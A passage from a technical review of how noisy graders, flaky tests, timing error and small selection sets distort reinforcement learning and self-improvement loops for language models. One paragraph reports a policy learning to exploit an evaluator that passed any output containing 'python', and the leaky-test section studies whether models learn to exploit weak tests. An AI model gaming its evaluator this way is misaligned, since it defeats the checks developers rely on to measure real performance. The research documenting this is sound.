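The formula is weak evidence for this conclusion because it adds the effects of compute and noise with no interaction term, so it would give a constant gap even if the real gap were closing. In a separate comparison with equal error rates, the larger model did better with 64 outputs per problem and 30% flips than with 4 outputs and no noise. More compute compensated for noise in that comparison, but it took 16 times as many outputs.

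Sampling more outputs per problem is also different from training for more steps. In Rad and colleagues' theory, a larger group of outputs makes each update less erratic but does not speed up learning on average. A direct test of longer training would keep the group size constant and train for many more steps.

Preliminary runs give Mitsuhashi and colleagues stronger support, because the training reward levelled off well before the end of the single pass at every noise level. This suggests that noise lowered the end point as well as slowing training. But they used a KL penalty, and Rad and colleagues' own equation predicts a lower end point in that case. Training settles where the reward, which moves the policy away from the reference model, balances the penalty, which pulls it back, and noise weakens only the reward's effect. Both papers may well be right about their own settings.

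Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. At 50% noise, their fitted formulas support this only for the larger model, whose final accuracy is 2.3 points lower with false negatives alone than with false positives alone. For the smaller model, false positives are worse by 4.4 points. The equation of motion would predict this reversal if the larger model usually solved the problems and the smaller one usually failed. Without noise and with eight outputs per problem, the formulas give a final accuracy of 61% for the larger model and 40% for the smaller one.

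However, these differences are small and come from single runs. The larger model's formula also implies that 30% false positives would improve accuracy by several points over a perfect evaluator. Mitsuhashi and colleagues advise readers to interpret this result carefully. It may come from fitting a smooth curve to results that drop steeply when both error rates are high.

### Wrong reference answers

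In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenge the evidence for noise tolerance more directly. An earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking software did not recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

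Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and software and a GPT-5 judge compared them with the supposedly wrong ones. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no errors.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned data with GRPO for three passes. A model trained entirely on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, starting at about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong.

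Even the model trained only on wrong answers improved on its starting accuracy, but it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Some of the apparent tolerance to noise in earlier work may therefore have come from models learning the format, which they can do even when the rewards don't depend on whether answers are correct.

The experiment used new outputs but did not redraw the errors. When a problem's reference answer is wrong, the evaluator always fails correct outputs and passes any that repeat the mistake, so J is zero or negative. The equation of motion applies to each input separately, so it predicts that the policy will not learn the correct answer to such a problem, and may learn the wrong one, even if the average J over the dataset is well above zero. Zhu and Kang's results do not contradict the theory, but they show that an average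 error rate can hide inputs on which training does harm.

The wrong answers were also especially easy to learn. They came from the model's own mistakes, and the policy earned 149% more reward from them than from correct answers. Other wrong answers might be harder to reinforce, though not necessarily safer. When Zhu and Kang used random answers instead, the model became worse than before training.

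Researchers also tested real mistakes by correcting a flawed dataset instead of adding noise to a clean one. They found errors in 372 of 600 sampled questions that models had to translate into database queries, then trained five models on the original sample and on a corrected version. Training on the original lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

### Errors shared by a whole group

Plesner and colleagues defend the more optimistic view in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and redrew the noise whenever a problem recurred. The policy generated new outputs throughout. Late in training, runs without added noise averaged 0.890 on 90 other problems, where the score is essentially the share of tests passed. Noise rates of 5% to 20% changed this average by less than one point, and a rate of 30% lowered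 it by two. Scores dropped sharply at noise rates of 40% and above. With so few problems and runs, the uncertainty is larger than most of these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

In these runs, the noise flipped every verdict in a group at once. Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of applying 10% noise, adding a second model, GLM4 9B, for this comparison. They ran most of these settings only once or twice.

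| What each flip changed | Final score, Qwen3 8B | Final score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every verdict in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every output in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every test, for one output | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, for one output | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but keeps their sizes. At a 10% flip rate, one update in ten is reversed and the rest are unchanged, so the average update is 80% of the clean one. A group of equally good outputs still has equal scores, so it does not change the policy.

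Independent flips, by contrast, create false differences in such groups. If all eight outputs are correct, a 10% flip rate has a 57% chance of marking at least one as wrong. This probably matters more as training goes on, because an improving policy produces more groups in which every output is correct.

The main result therefore concerns an unusually harmless kind of noise. When a judge grades outputs separately, its scoring noise should be mostly independent, so the last two rows are the better guide. They show losses of two to five points at a noise rate of only 10%.

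Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judge models, which predicted whether each program would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the clean runs. With the smaller judge, the rewards kept rising while the true score fell, which suggests that the judge made errors the policy could exploit, unlike random flips.

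### Why the results differ

The studies often disagree because they added different noise:

| Study | What the noise changed | Frozen or redrawn | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Preference labels | Frozen | Fixed |
| Yuan | Recorded outcomes | Frozen | Fixed |
| Rad and colleagues | The verdict on each output | Redrawn | New |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | The verdict on each output | Redrawn | New |
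| Zhu and Kang | Reference answers | Same error on every pass | New |
| Plesner and colleagues | Usually every verdict in a group | Redrawn | New |

The central disagreement, over whether noise lowers the accuracy a model eventually reaches, remains open. No online experiment here trained without a KL penalty for long enough to show whether a noisy run catches up with a clean one. The answer may not matter much to most developers, because they have limited budgets and often use a KL penalty. Under those conditions, independent noise usually lowered accuracy.

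The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at a flip rate of 30%. J was 0.4 in the Llama run, so the equation of motion predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to what the models learned before this stage. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics, and after Llama was given more mathematical training, it responded to rewards much as Qwen does. A noisy reward may be enough to bring out an ability a model already has, but not to teach a new one. If so, results from Qwen models on mathematics overstate how much noise other models can tolerate.

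Details of the training method can matter just as much. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Those runs omitted GRPO's usual clipping rule, and restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

### Applying the online results to a fixed log

J has the same meaning for a log. If J is positive for an input, the good outputs can be identified with enough data, but if it is zero or negative, more data of the same kind will not help. Zhu and Kang's experiment is a good reason to estimate J separately for different kinds of input, since a judge that is useful on average may be uninformative on, for example, the hardest problems.

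The advice to compensate for noise by training longer does not apply to a fixed log, because extra passes repeat the same noisy grades. In Yuan's experiment, extra passes left the model worse than it was at the start. With a log, adding more graded outputs is the equivalent of training for more steps.

Suppose two kinds of answer have true pass rates of 45% and 55%. If each verdict has a 30% chance of being flipped, their expected recorded pass rates are 48% and 52%. The noise multiplies the gap by J, which is 0.4 here, but barely changes the variance of the verdicts. Detecting the gap with the same confidence therefore takes about 1/J², or 6.25, times as many outputs.

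For the same reason, a developer should not treat the 20% or 30% in Plesner and colleagues' results as a safe noise level for a log. In Yuan's experiment, which is the closest match to a log, 30% noise lowered performance by four points with early stopping and by nearly 20 without it.

A policy that trains only on a fixed log cannot earn new rewards by exploiting the evaluator's errors, although it can still copy outputs in the log that were wrongly passed. In online training, a policy can discover outputs that fool the evaluator and then produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a test by Egashira and colleagues in which the evaluator wrongly passed outputs containing the word "python". The policy learned to exploit this error, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The same risk arises if the developer fits a reward model to the log and uses it to grade new outputs, because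 the policy can then find and exploit the reward model's errors.

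## Observations of real evaluators and selection loops

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the size and type of the errors. The errors in this section occurred naturally in real evaluators, often several kinds at once.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code has not changed. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky.

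Flaky tests are also common in the data used to train software agents. The method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) works only if the same code always gets the same verdict, so its developers ran each task three times and dropped the inconsistent ones. This removed 166 of 2,438 tasks (about 7%) from SWE-Gym, a public training set. Most of the dropped tests depended on the order in which a program loops through a set, on randomised hashes or on time-zone conversions. Some flaky tests survived the filter, such as tests that depend on the order in which the computer lists files. The paper treats the remaining flakiness as extra noise in the reward.

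Running a test three times is enough to catch only the worst cases of randomness. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same verdict in all three runs. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark in which models speed up real software, ran its correctness tests ten times, which would still miss such a test 35% of the time.

Low rates of flakiness add up because an output normally has to pass every test. If a suite has 20 tests and each independently fails correct code 1% of the time, about 18% of correct outputs fail. Flakiness rarely helps a wrong output, which would have to pass by chance every test that should have caught it. Flaky tests therefore probably cause many more false negatives than false positives.

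The problem may grow as agents write more of the tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a program that looks for risky patterns flagged 43.5% of agent-written tests as potentially flaky, compared with 30.1% of human-written ones. The agent-written tests more often handled random values and file access in risky ways. These figures count warnings, so the share of tests that are actually flaky is probably lower.

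### Running times

Speed is harder to score than correctness because every measurement varies a little. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs with a standard benchmarking tool. On average, the supposedly faster program in each pair appeared to be 1.12 times as fast as the other. In the top 5% of pairs, the apparent speedup was 1.91.

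Part of that average may come from dividing one noisy time by another. Suppose a program takes 1 second on half its runs and 2 seconds on the rest. Dividing one run's time by another's gives 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the average "speedup" is 1.125. When a log records speed as a ratio of two noisy times, the average ratio will therefore tend to exceed 1 even if the programs have not become faster.

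Shypula and colleagues built a training set from CodeNet, a collection of programmers' contest submissions with recorded running times. They paired an earlier submission with a later one by the same programmer if the later one was more than 10% faster. The recorded times turned out to be inconsistent, so this rule would have let in pairs that differed only by luck. They replaced the recorded times with times from gem5, a detailed processor simulator that gives a deterministic program the same running time on every run. Producing a training set of about 78,000 pairs took more than 42.8 million simulations.

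The simulator removes scoring noise but can leave persistent error, because it models one kind of Intel processor and any difference from real machines recurs in every measurement. Repeatable times were especially useful for one training method, which tagged each program with a speed score from 1 to 10 and then asked the model for a program that scores 10. As the Connect Four example showed, a model trained this way can learn to produce outputs that scored high by luck.

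Developers can also get usable times from real hardware, but it takes work. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, ranked programs by speed against human solutions to the same contest problems. When they reran unchanged code on the machines that were also running the training, its rank moved by 41.2 percentile points on average. They made three changes:

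- They moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each program.
- They generated tests with larger inputs. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the ranking.
- They corrected for drift in the timing service. Before the correction, stored times had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with fresh ones. A linear adjustment for the state of the service raised it to 0.96.

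The third change matters most for logs because it suggests that all times measured under the same conditions shared much of the error, so a developer could remove that error without timing every program again. With the final scoring method, a program's score varied by about 3 percentile points across repeated measurements, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

After training on these times, CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model, wrote solutions that were both correct and in the faster half of human solutions in 50.4% of attempts, compared with 30.7% after training on correctness alone. Adding running time to the reward without these changes had achieved very little. However, Chambon and colleagues also changed the reward and the training algorithm, so the gain can't be attributed to less noise alone.

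Some developers concentrate their checks on surprising results. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model to write faster code for graphics processors, timed each candidate for 30 minutes and discarded measurements that varied too much. It also timed a candidate again if its speedup exceeded 3x or was more than twice the previous record, and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. Regrading these results is sensible because the winner's curse is largest for record scores.

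Rerunning a program does not expose every timing error. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes two implementations that should have been equally fast but differed by about 10%. The difference came from how the compiled code happened to line up in memory, which stays the same every time the same file runs. Building 16 copies with irrelevant constants added revealed the problem.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

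*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured what happens when a model trains on a test suite that is repeatable but passes some wrong programs. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public set. Five runs earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and five for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps. All the models were graded on 292 other tasks with the larger set of tests.

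The original tests gave out 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the models trained on them ended up only 0.20 points worse on the other tasks. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval on this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that the study had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

Overly strict generated tests explain only part of the extra reward. The study went through all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and found that about 48% were really wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). The others failed because of faulty generated tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. Repeating the experiment with two other small models put the share of wrong programs at 45% and 63%.

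According to the study, rewarding wrong programs did little harm because training did not teach the models to exploit the weak tests. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow, even in longer runs of 800 steps, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. When a group contained both right and wrong programs that passed, all of them got the same reward, so GRPO received no signal favoring the wrong ones. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set.

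The result is only somewhat reassuring because training improved the first model by only about 2 to 3 points on the MBPP tasks and less than 2 points on the others. A loss of 0.75 points from the errors would have been at least a quarter of that improvement. Larger models trained for longer might also find mistakes that these models did not make.

The experiment also does not measure the effect of scoring noise, because the original tests pass the same wrong program every time. A second test suite exposes these persistent errors, and the check takes little compute. Before training, the study ran 16 of the untrained model's programs per task through both suites. The results predicted which tasks would reward the most wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the wrong passes came from 18 of the 250 tasks. A developer could run the same check on a log of stored programs.

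### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many systems now improve themselves by proposing a change to their own instructions, scoring the new version on a small set of questions, and keeping it if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests how far such scores can be trusted.

Hu and Tang's main experiments used three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Qwen2.5 models started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which was fixed for the whole run. The "greedy" rule kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu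 and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used.

Most of the noise in these scores comes from the choice of questions. If an instruction would get 60% of all possible questions right, its score on 16 random ones has a standard deviation of 12 points. Rerunning the same instruction on the same questions changes the score much less. The models used no sampling, and software compared their answers with a key. Server effects still changed some results between runs, at most 1.5% on TREC and Banking77 but up to 9.8% on GSM8K, because the model writes longer answers there. By comparison, rewriting an instruction typically had an effect equivalent to changing about 3% to 20% of the results. A developer who wants more accurate scores should usually add questions instead of repeating the same ones.

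Hu and Tang registered their main study in advance and ran each setting eight times. The table gives the results for the greedy rule, in percentage points. "Overstatement" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 unused questions.

| Task and model size | Overstatement, 16 questions | 64 questions | 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
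|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. On Banking77, the measured improvement was 12.5 points, although the instructions had become slightly worse. With 256 questions, the final scores were 1 to 5 points too high. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no clear difference to real accuracy on the other two tasks.

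The overstatement arose partly because most proposals were bad. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were better than the current one. When real improvements are rare, a large share of apparent ones are due to luck. With 16 questions, the best version's real lead over the others in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. This agrees well with the winner's curse formula once the formula accounts for errors that the versions share.

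A stricter rule for accepting changes seems like an obvious remedy, and Hu and Tang tested three with 16 questions:

- A significance test at the 5% level accepted only three changes in 32 runs. On TREC it gave up 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.
- A rule that picked the best version on half the questions, and kept it only if it also won on the other half, ended 1.6 points below greedy on average.
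- A Bayesian rule, which discounted each measured gain using results from an earlier pilot, ended 2.1 points below greedy.

The last two differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that either rule was better than greedy over whole runs.

This is surprising because stricter rules did help in single decisions. In a separate analysis that drew 16 fresh questions each time, greedy decisions lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while Bayesian decisions raised it by 0.28, mainly because the Bayesian rule accepted 8% of changes and the greedy rule accepted 44%.

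Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the questions already makes the greedy rule stricter. An instruction that wins with a lucky score keeps that score, and any new version has to beat it, an effect they call "lock-in". Consistent with this, the measured gains from changes accepted later in a run were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 points predicted for fresh questions. In a small trial with three runs per condition, drawing 64 new questions every round doubled the number of accepted changes but reduced the real gain from 21.3 to 14.4 points. This evidence is suggestive, and Hu and Tang do not call it proof. If they are right, frozen noise limits some of the damage it causes, although it may also block real improvements.

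The overstatement also occurred outside their own loop. They tested GEPA and MIPROv2, two published programs for improving instructions. Starting from an instruction that was already good, GEPA with 16 validation questions reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. More validation questions made GEPA's reports much more accurate but did not improve its results, probably because a small set let it try about ten times as many candidates for the same number of model calls. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same candidates with 256 questions as with 16, and its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 and 5.8 with 16.

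The simplest precaution is to keep some questions out of the loop. Scoring only the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions added about a tenth to the evaluation required by a 16-question loop. This removed the average overstatement in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain, so a developer would need a few hundred questions to detect small improvements.

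A developer who compares many trained policies on one graded set and keeps the best is running a similar loop by hand, so the same precaution applies.

### Comparing policies with a calibrated judge

Accurate scores for unused questions may be expensive if the task has no answer key. Landesberg and Narayan tested a compromise in the study mentioned earlier, which found that reweighting a log ranked policies less accurately than guessing. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided trusted scores for a small share of them. To calibrate the cheap scores, they fitted a curve that converts them into estimates of GPT-5's. The curve could never slope downwards, and the best version also accounted for response length.

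The best calibration raised the share of policy pairs ordered correctly only slightly, from 90.9% to 94.4%. Calibration improved the estimated values much more, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the right value, because averaging over thousands of responses made the estimates very precise without removing the judge's persistent error. With calibration, about 95% of the intervals contained the right value when they also allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve.

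Noise in the judge cannot explain why reweighting did so badly, because the judge ran at temperature zero and the successful method relied on the same judge. The log's poor coverage was a more basic problem than the few very large weights that Landesberg and Narayan first suspected. For the three policies that differed from the one that produced the log, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were of a kind those policies would typically write. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the log to more than 80%, but the method still ordered only 47% of pairs correctly.

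Besides the coverage problem, the probabilities used to calculate the weights must have been unreliable. One of the policies used the same model and prompt as the policy behind the log, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suggest two possible causes: differences in how software splits text into tokens, and variation in the commercial service. Developers who plan to reweight a log should first run this test with an identical policy, since it needs no new scores from the evaluator.

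The trusted scores were noisy too, since GPT-5 graded each response only once, at temperature 1. This noise should do little harm, because the trusted score is the target of the calibration, not an input. Any persistent error in GPT-5's scores is a bigger concern, because the study treats those scores as the truth.

A calibration can also fail on a new policy. One policy in the test wrote deliberately unhelpful answers, and the calibrated judge overrated them by 0.31 points on average, almost a third of the scale. It still ranked that policy last. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 trusted scores for each new policy to check whether the calibration still holds.

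### Judges that choose poorly among several outputs

A judge can be good enough to compare policies but poor at picking the best of several responses to one prompt. Preference pairs, GRPO and best-of-n selection all depend on the second ability. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable, but among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest score gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have given. The judge found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

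One main reason was that 74% of the variance in the judge's scores was between prompts. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and recognising this raises a judge's overall correlation but doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. The other main reason was that the judge used only about 20 different scores, so about two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In Landesberg's example, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the average quality is about 0.74.

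The judge ran at temperature zero, so most of its errors were probably persistent. But the same division of variance also makes scoring noise more harmful. Suppose noise accounts for 10% of the total variance in a log, so its reliability is 90%. If only 26% of the total variance is between responses to the same prompt, and the noise is independent for each response, noise makes up 38% of the variance within prompts. The reliability of comparisons within a prompt is therefore only 62%. Developers who use a log for such comparisons should measure reliability within prompts.

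A judge's measured quality also depends on which responses are in the test. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

Calibration does not help with this problem, because an increasing curve keeps the scores in the same order and leaves ties tied. In a test of five judges, calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left the quality of the chosen responses almost unchanged. Choosing a better judge made much more difference, with GPT-5.2 achieving 69% of the possible improvement and Llama 3.3 70B achieving 19%.

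Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can also help. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test that used four responses per prompt and accounted for the extra comparisons, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

The 21% figure may be somewhat too pessimistic. Landesberg defines the perfect choice as the response with the highest reference score. If the reference scores are noisy, that top score is partly luck, and not even a perfect judge could achieve the full improvement. The set of policies matches the one used by Landesberg and Narayan, who graded each response once at temperature 1 to get their trusted scores. If the reference scores are those same scores, grading a sample of the responses several more times would show how much of the judge's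 apparent failure comes from noise in the reference.

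## Trials of averaging repeated scores

### What extra gradings do to the noise

The simplest remedy for scoring noise is to grade each output several times and record the average. If the errors in k gradings are independent and each has variance σ², the error in the average has variance σ²/k. The typical error therefore shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four gradings.

Averaging k scores also raises reliability from s²/(s² + σ²) to s²/(s² + σ²/k), where s² is the variance of expected scores across the log. This is another form of the Spearman–Brown formula, which was used earlier to calibrate averaged scores.

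The table assumes that s and σ are both 1 point. The last column gives the probability that response B's average score is higher than response A's, which is Φ(−0.5√(k/2)) when their expected scores are 6.5 and 7.0.

| Gradings per output | Noise standard deviation | Reliability | Chance that B outscores A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 24% |
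| 8 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 8% |

The first few gradings raise reliability the most, but close pairs remain hard to rank. Reducing the chance of misranking them to below 1% would take 44 gradings of each response.

When an evaluator gives repeated pass/fail verdicts, a developer can record either their average or the majority verdict. For the earlier evaluator with random errors of 20% in both directions, averaging leaves J at 0.6. Taking the majority of three verdicts passes 89.6% of good outputs and 10.4% of bad ones, which raises J to 0.79. But voting helps only on outputs that the evaluator usually judges correctly. If it passes a particular good output 40% of the time, the majority of three verdicts passes that output 35% of the time.

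Neither method removes persistent error, and both can make its effects worse. In the earlier case where B is better but the judge overrates A for its length, 64% of labels wrongly favour A when each response is graded once, and 92% do when each is graded sixteen times.

### Whether to regrade old outputs or grade new ones

Suppose a developer wants to know a policy's average score and grades n outputs k times each. The variance of the estimate is

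s²/n + σ²/(nk)

When the total number of gradings, nk, is fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as n grows. If producing new outputs takes no extra resources, it is therefore best to grade each output once, however noisy the evaluator is.

Outputs are rarely free. If an output costs c and a grading costs g, the total cost is n(c + kg). For a given total, the variance is proportional to

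(s² + σ²/k)(c + kg)

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k = √((σ²/s²) × (c/g))

If reliability is 0.5 and an output costs nine times as much as a grading, the best number of gradings per output (k) is 3, and the variance is 20% lower than with single gradings at the same total cost. With noise of 0.6 points and expected scores that vary by 2 points, a second grading is worthwhile only if an output costs more than 22 times as much as a grading. That ratio is unlikely for a short chat response, which may cost no more to write than to judge, but quite plausible for an agent that works on a program for an hour.

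If new outputs are free to generate, grading more of them is also a better way to find a good one than grading the same outputs repeatedly. With s and σ both 1, grading eight outputs four times each and picking the highest average gives a winner with an expected score 1.27 points above the mean. Grading 32 different outputs once each raises this to 1.46. The winner's observed score then overstates its expected score by 1.46 points, compared with 0.32 when eight outputs are graded four times, but the developer can correct this by grading the winner again and using only the new scores to describe it.

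A closed log changes the choice because n is fixed. The original policy may be gone, or the inputs may have come from users who will not ask the same things again. Regrading is then the only use for a grading budget, and the question is whether it achieves enough to be worth buying:

- For a policy's average score, regrading reduces only the second term of the variance. Unlimited regrading would halve the variance at a reliability of 0.5, but reduce it by only 8% at a reliability of 92%.
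- For the average over exactly the outputs in the log, the first term disappears, and four gradings cut the whole variance to a quarter.
- For a value estimate, regrading can be nearly as good as new data. In the linear model described earlier, with 100 features, 1,000 outputs and noise of one point, three extra gradings per output reduce the typical error from 0.33 to 0.17 points. Getting the same result from new outputs would take about 2,700 of them.

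The third calculation favours regrading because expected scores in its model are exactly linear in the features. A real log may also lack whole kinds of output, and regrading cannot supply those. Before regrading an old log, a developer should regrade a small sample and compare its average with the stored scores, in case the provider has changed the judge.

### Evidence from labelling experiments

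The same choice arises when people label training data. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied it with 12 datasets and a decision-tree learner. They hid the true yes/no labels and generated noisy ones, each correct with probability p, then tested the trees against the true labels.

Relabelling existing examples sometimes improved accuracy more than labelling new ones, even when the new examples were free. This happened on a dataset of mushrooms with p = 0.6 and 100 existing examples. With p = 0.8 and 50 examples, labelling new examples was better. Sheng and colleagues explain the difference by the slope of the learning curve. Relabelling helps more when the labels are very noisy and the learner already has enough examples that a few more add little. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, and p was 0.6, using the majority of five labels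 per example beat using single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

These results depend on the learner as well as the noise. In the linear model, grading new outputs is always at least as good as regrading old ones if the new outputs cost nothing. A decision tree divides its examples into small groups, so wrong labels probably harm it more than they harm a model that pools information across the whole dataset. The noise was also artificial, with every example equally hard to label and all errors independent.

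Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reach the opposite conclusion for a different task, finding the more accurate of two classifiers. They prove that, with a large enough labeling budget, collecting one label on each of many examples is more likely to identify the better classifier than taking a majority vote of several labels on each of fewer examples. They conjecture that the same holds for small budgets, and found no exception in a numerical search of more than four billion settings.

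The case of three votes shows why. If each label is correct with probability q, the expected accuracy gap between the classifiers on the noisy test is proportional to 2q − 1. A vote of three multiplies this gap by

1 + 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than 1.5. Using the labels on three times as many examples instead reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The vote never catches up.

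The theorem requires that each label be more likely right than wrong and that unlabelled examples be cheap. The label errors must not favour the worse classifier, as they might if its developers had trained it on part of the test set. Voting must also not help much more on the examples that the better classifier gets right. The theorem applies only to ranking classifiers. Dorner and Hardt exclude measuring a classifier's exact accuracy, since noisy labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%.

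For a graded log, the theorem applies most directly to comparing two reward models on held-out preference pairs. If more pairs are available, the developer should label each once. The theorem doesn't cover training, but Dorner and Hardt cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in which, under realistic noise, single labels on more examples also worked better for fine-tuning language models, which is closer to today's practice than training decision trees.

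In a closed log, voting keeps its benefit without reducing the sample size. With 20% errors of both kinds, a vote of three multiplies J by 1.32. Since the data needed to detect a difference is proportional to 1/J², this helps about as much as having 74% more outputs. The developer needs a third grading only when the first two differ, because otherwise it cannot change the majority. At these error rates, this takes an average of 2.32 gradings per output and gives the same labels as grading every output three times.

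### Giving more gradings to some outputs

Grading every output the same number of times wastes effort if some scores are much noisier than others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) study how to divide B gradings among K outputs to minimise the largest error in any output's average score.

If the noise variance σᵢ² of each output is known, the rule gives the next grading to the output with the largest σᵢ²/nᵢ, which is the current noise variance of its average score after nᵢ gradings. Each output ends up with a share of the budget proportional to its noise variance. For two outputs with noise standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.4 points and a budget of 100 gradings, the shares are 2 and 98, and both averages have a variance of 0.02. With 50 gradings each, the noisier output's average would have a variance of 0.039.

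In practice the variances are unknown, so a second algorithm estimates them along the way:

1. Grade every output the same number of times, about 20 in the experiments.
2. Estimate each output's noise variance from its own scores.
3. Inflate each estimate by a factor that shrinks as the output gets more gradings. This guards against giving too few to an output whose early scores happened to agree.
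4. Grade the output with the largest inflated variance divided by its number of gradings, then update its estimates.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, and record each output's average.

For normally distributed noise, Saha and colleagues prove that the largest error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

√((σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/B × log(4KB/δ))

where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The version with known variances has almost the same bound.

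Saha and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each rated every response 30 times on four attributes, and the researchers simulated new gradings by drawing from these ratings. With 50,000 gradings, the adaptive method's largest error was 16% to 36% lower than equal allocation's. They say the method needs about half as many gradings as equal allocation to reach the same error. That is roughly right, although in four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, its error at 50,000 gradings was still 6% to 22% higher than equal allocation's at 100,000.

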